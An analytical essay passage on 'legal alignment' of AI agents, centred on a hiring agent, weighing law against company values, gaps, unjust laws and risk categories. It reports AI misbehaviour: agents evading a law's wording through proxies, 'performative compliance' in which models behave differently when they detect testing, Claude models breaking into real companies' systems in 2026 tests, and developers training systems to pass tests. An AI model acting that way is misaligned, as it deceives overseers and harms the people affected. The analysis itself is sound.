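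Hernandez Delgado finds working precedents for this in Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts. Neither is a legal person, yet each holds its own assets, needs official approval and can face claims or sanctions. An AI hiring agent could similarly have a fund from which a court could compensate applicants the agent had wronged. Kolt and colleagues' version needs no such change in the law.

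O'Keefe had earlier sketched how an agent might decide whether to act, in a procedure that Boeglin reproduces. Applied to hiring, it would work roughly as follows:

1. If the action is clearly illegal, the agent refuses. An example is rejecting everyone with a foreign-sounding name.
2. If the action may be illegal, such as marking down gaps in employment, the agent gives all the relevant facts to a legal adviser, who may be a person or another AI system. It then weighs the likely legal consequences against the benefit to its user.
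3. Otherwise, it goes ahead. An example is listing first the applicants who hold the licence that a lorry driver needs.

Developers could build in this behaviour by training a model on more legal texts, writing legal duties into the document that describes how it should behave, giving it a tool for looking up current law, or filtering out unlawful actions before the model carries them out.

### Why use law and not a company's own values?

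AI companies already write down the values they want their models to have. The original constitution for Anthropic's Claude, published in 2023, drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic chose those sources with almost no public input. Kolt and colleagues argue that law has a better claim to guide AI systems because, in a democracy, people can read a statute, vote against the politicians who passed it and challenge it in court.

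This argument is particularly strong for hiring. A job applicant did not choose the tool, its developer or the developer's values, but she at least has a vote on the laws of her country. Law also partly answers the question of whose values should count. Employers, applicants and voters may disagree about equality between men and women at work, but European legislators have decided much of what they disagree about, and the losing side has to comply.

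Law is also more detailed than most statements of values. A company may give its model a principle and a few examples, while courts have applied discrimination law to thousands of real disputes. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' documents have become longer and better at handling conflicts between principles, so this advantage is shrinking. Legislators also keep the law up to date, at least in theory, and developers can follow their changes without rethinking the values themselves.

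Boeglin adds that these many examples make law easier for a machine to learn than ethics, and that lawyers agree about what is legal more often than people agree about what is right. He points out that American appeal courts uphold more than 90 per cent of the decisions they review. The figure exaggerates the agreement, because appeal judges defer to trial judges on many questions and can uphold a ruling they would not have made themselves. Still, few, if any, moral theories seem to have a comparable record of settled cases.

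Kolt and colleagues suggest that legal alignment could benefit developers financially rather than cost them money, because an employer would probably pay more for an agent that keeps it out of court. They also find some support for legal alignment in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which refer to conduct by a model that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a human did it.

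### When the law is silent, unjust or contradictory

If no statute forbids employers from favouring applicants who have few alternatives to a badly paid job, a legally aligned agent will favour those applicants when an employer asks it to. Boeglin replies that gaps in the law matter less than they seem to, because most AI systems will act on someone's behalf and can leave further moral questions to that person. Here that person is the employer who gave the instruction, so leaving the question to them does not protect the applicants.

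Kolt and colleagues are more modest, calling legal alignment a "lower bound" that is necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Borrowing duties from other relationships can also narrow some of the gaps. Boeglin discusses the Florida teenager whose mother sued Character.AI after his death. The chatbot had stayed in character when he spoke of suicide. A human with a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that a guardian or trustee owes, would probably have had to notice his condition and stop playing along. Developers could train companion chatbots to that standard now, although no law yet treats the chatbots as fiduciaries.

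Unjust laws are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not help enforce laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. But a system that chooses which laws to obey needs a standard from outside those laws, and that standard may again be a company's own values. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights law as the higher standard, which is at least public, though governments disagree about what it requires.

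Boeglin argues that a bad law should be reformed for everyone, and that any rival set of norms would have a weaker claim to legitimacy. This is convincing in a working democracy. In a dictatorship, however, citizens may have no means of reform, and an obedient AI system would make a bad law easier to enforce than it was when officials could quietly ignore it. Hernandez Delgado points out that even in democracies, laws can lag behind social change and reflect the prejudices of powerful groups.

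Laws also conflict across jurisdictions. Suppose the hiring agent's developer is in California, the employer has offices in Munich and Texas, and the agent gives women a small bonus to offset the bias in its training data. According to Herbosch, most European countries leave more room for such measures than American law does, though under strict conditions, so the same bonus could be lawful in Munich and unlawful in Texas. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could use location data, contracts and up-to-date legal databases to work out which law applies, but they leave open who has the authority to decide. Boeglin considers the variation a strength because it would keep any single company from imposing its values on the whole world. The place of work usually determines which law applies to hiring, but the applicable law would be much harder to determine for an agent that negotiates,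 buys and publishes in ten countries at once.

### The letter and the spirit

Hernandez Delgado's sharpest objection is that law-following leaves developers with the problem of values it was meant to avoid. An agent that obeys only the wording of a law may find the easiest way around it. If told not to consider an applicant's sex, it might rely instead on career breaks or membership of a women's football club. To avoid this, the agent has to follow the spirit of the law, but working out a rule's purpose requires moral and social judgement.

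Kolt and colleagues reply that lawyers have tools for this kind of judgement, including precedents, rules of interpretation and a ban on abusive arguments. They also suggest that an agent might come to treat the law as a standard for its own conduct, not merely as a source of penalties to avoid. The first point is stronger. Whether marking down career breaks defeats the purpose of discrimination law is a much narrower question than what is good, and an agent can consult decided cases to answer it. Some moral judgement remains, but statutes and precedents limit it. The second point is weaker because it describes a desired outcome without explaining how to achieve it.

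Full obedience would also cause problems. Legislators write many laws assuming that people will occasionally break them, and Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. Boeglin therefore suggests that AI systems be guided but not governed by rules. The systems would focus on serious risks of breaking laws that authorities regularly enforce and that carry meaningful penalties.

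That would keep agents useful but weaken protection where people need it most. Given the low fines and weak enforcement of New York City's hiring law, an agent that followed Boeglin's advice might reasonably conclude that it could ignore the law. The second step of O'Keefe's procedure has the same weakness, because the likely legal consequences are small wherever enforcement is poor. Developers could avoid this by giving more weight to the harm a law is meant to prevent than to the chance of a penalty, but that again requires a judgement about values.

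### Can developers make a system obey?

Even a perfect legal code is useless if an AI agent does not reliably follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current methods cannot guarantee that a system will follow the law, even when developers train it to. Hernandez Delgado objects that they give no technical reason to think that obedience to the law is easier to instil than other values. Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when nobody is checking. In experiments from 2024, models behaved differently when they detected that they were being evaluated.

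Knowing the law is probably now a smaller obstacle for AI systems than judging the facts, because a system that misjudges the facts can break the law even if it reasons about the law correctly. During security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. They knew that hacking is a crime, but they dismissed or misread evidence that their surroundings were real.

Most legal tests for AI measure whether a model can answer legal questions. Kolt and colleagues want tests of whether agents obey the law while doing other tasks, such as writing an advertisement or building a website. Existing tests of this kind cover only narrow areas, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Kolt and colleagues admit that developers might train for such tests without making their systems more law-abiding, so they recommend also studying real use and trying to provoke violations. Hernandez Delgado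 would add monitoring after release and limits on what an agent is able to do.

In a field as narrow as hiring, an inspector could usefully test an agent by hiding 500 unlawful instructions among ordinary work and counting how many it obeys. If it refused all 500, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that it would obey fewer than about 0.6 per cent of similar instructions. The result would be little guide to how the agent would respond to a new kind of instruction, or how it would behave in real work if it had recognised the test. But it would be better evidence about the agent's behaviour than a file of documents, and the provider of a hiring tool could produce it today.

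### Which designs still need risk categories?

The designs differ in what they do for people the present categories leave out, and in how much of the category system they would replace.

| Design | Fixed-points spreadsheet | Companion chatbot that makes users dependent | Effect on risk categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights at every risk level | Covered | Covered only if it breaks privacy, consumer or similar law | Sits beside them |
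| Case-by-case test | Not covered unless lawmakers widen the definition of an AI system | Covered if the provider's assessment finds a high risk | Replaces the closed list but keeps the high-risk class |
| Community acceptability | Covered if someone convenes a panel | Covered if someone convenes a panel | Needs them, or another way to choose systems |
| Management duties for all | Depends on the law's scope | Covered | Replaces them for duties; inspectors still rank firms |
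| Liability | Covered | Covered if the user can prove damage | Needs none, but works better with record-keeping duties |
| Legal alignment | Hardly relevant, since the spreadsheet takes no decisions of its own | Covered as far as developers adopt duties such as loyalty | Sits beside them; certification would need them |

Supporters of legal alignment would still rely on risk categories, even though a system that obeyed every law would need less supervision. Kolt and colleagues write that legal alignment is no substitute for regulation, particularly for rules that make companies pay for the harm their systems cause. They suggest that some AI systems should need a certificate of legal alignment before use in high-risk domains. O'Keefe and colleagues would likewise require approval in high-risk areas, above all for government use. Someone would have to decide which domains are high-risk, and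 the initial list would probably be very similar to Annex III.

Boeglin would instead connect the two by letting a developer show that its system poses little risk because it follows the law. That would reward good behaviour, but as with safety benchmarks, it would also give developers a reason to train systems just to pass the test. Adding the certificate to the existing duties would be safer. The hiring agent would stay high-risk whatever its score, and its provider would have to show, for the first time, how the agent responds when an employer asks it to discriminate.
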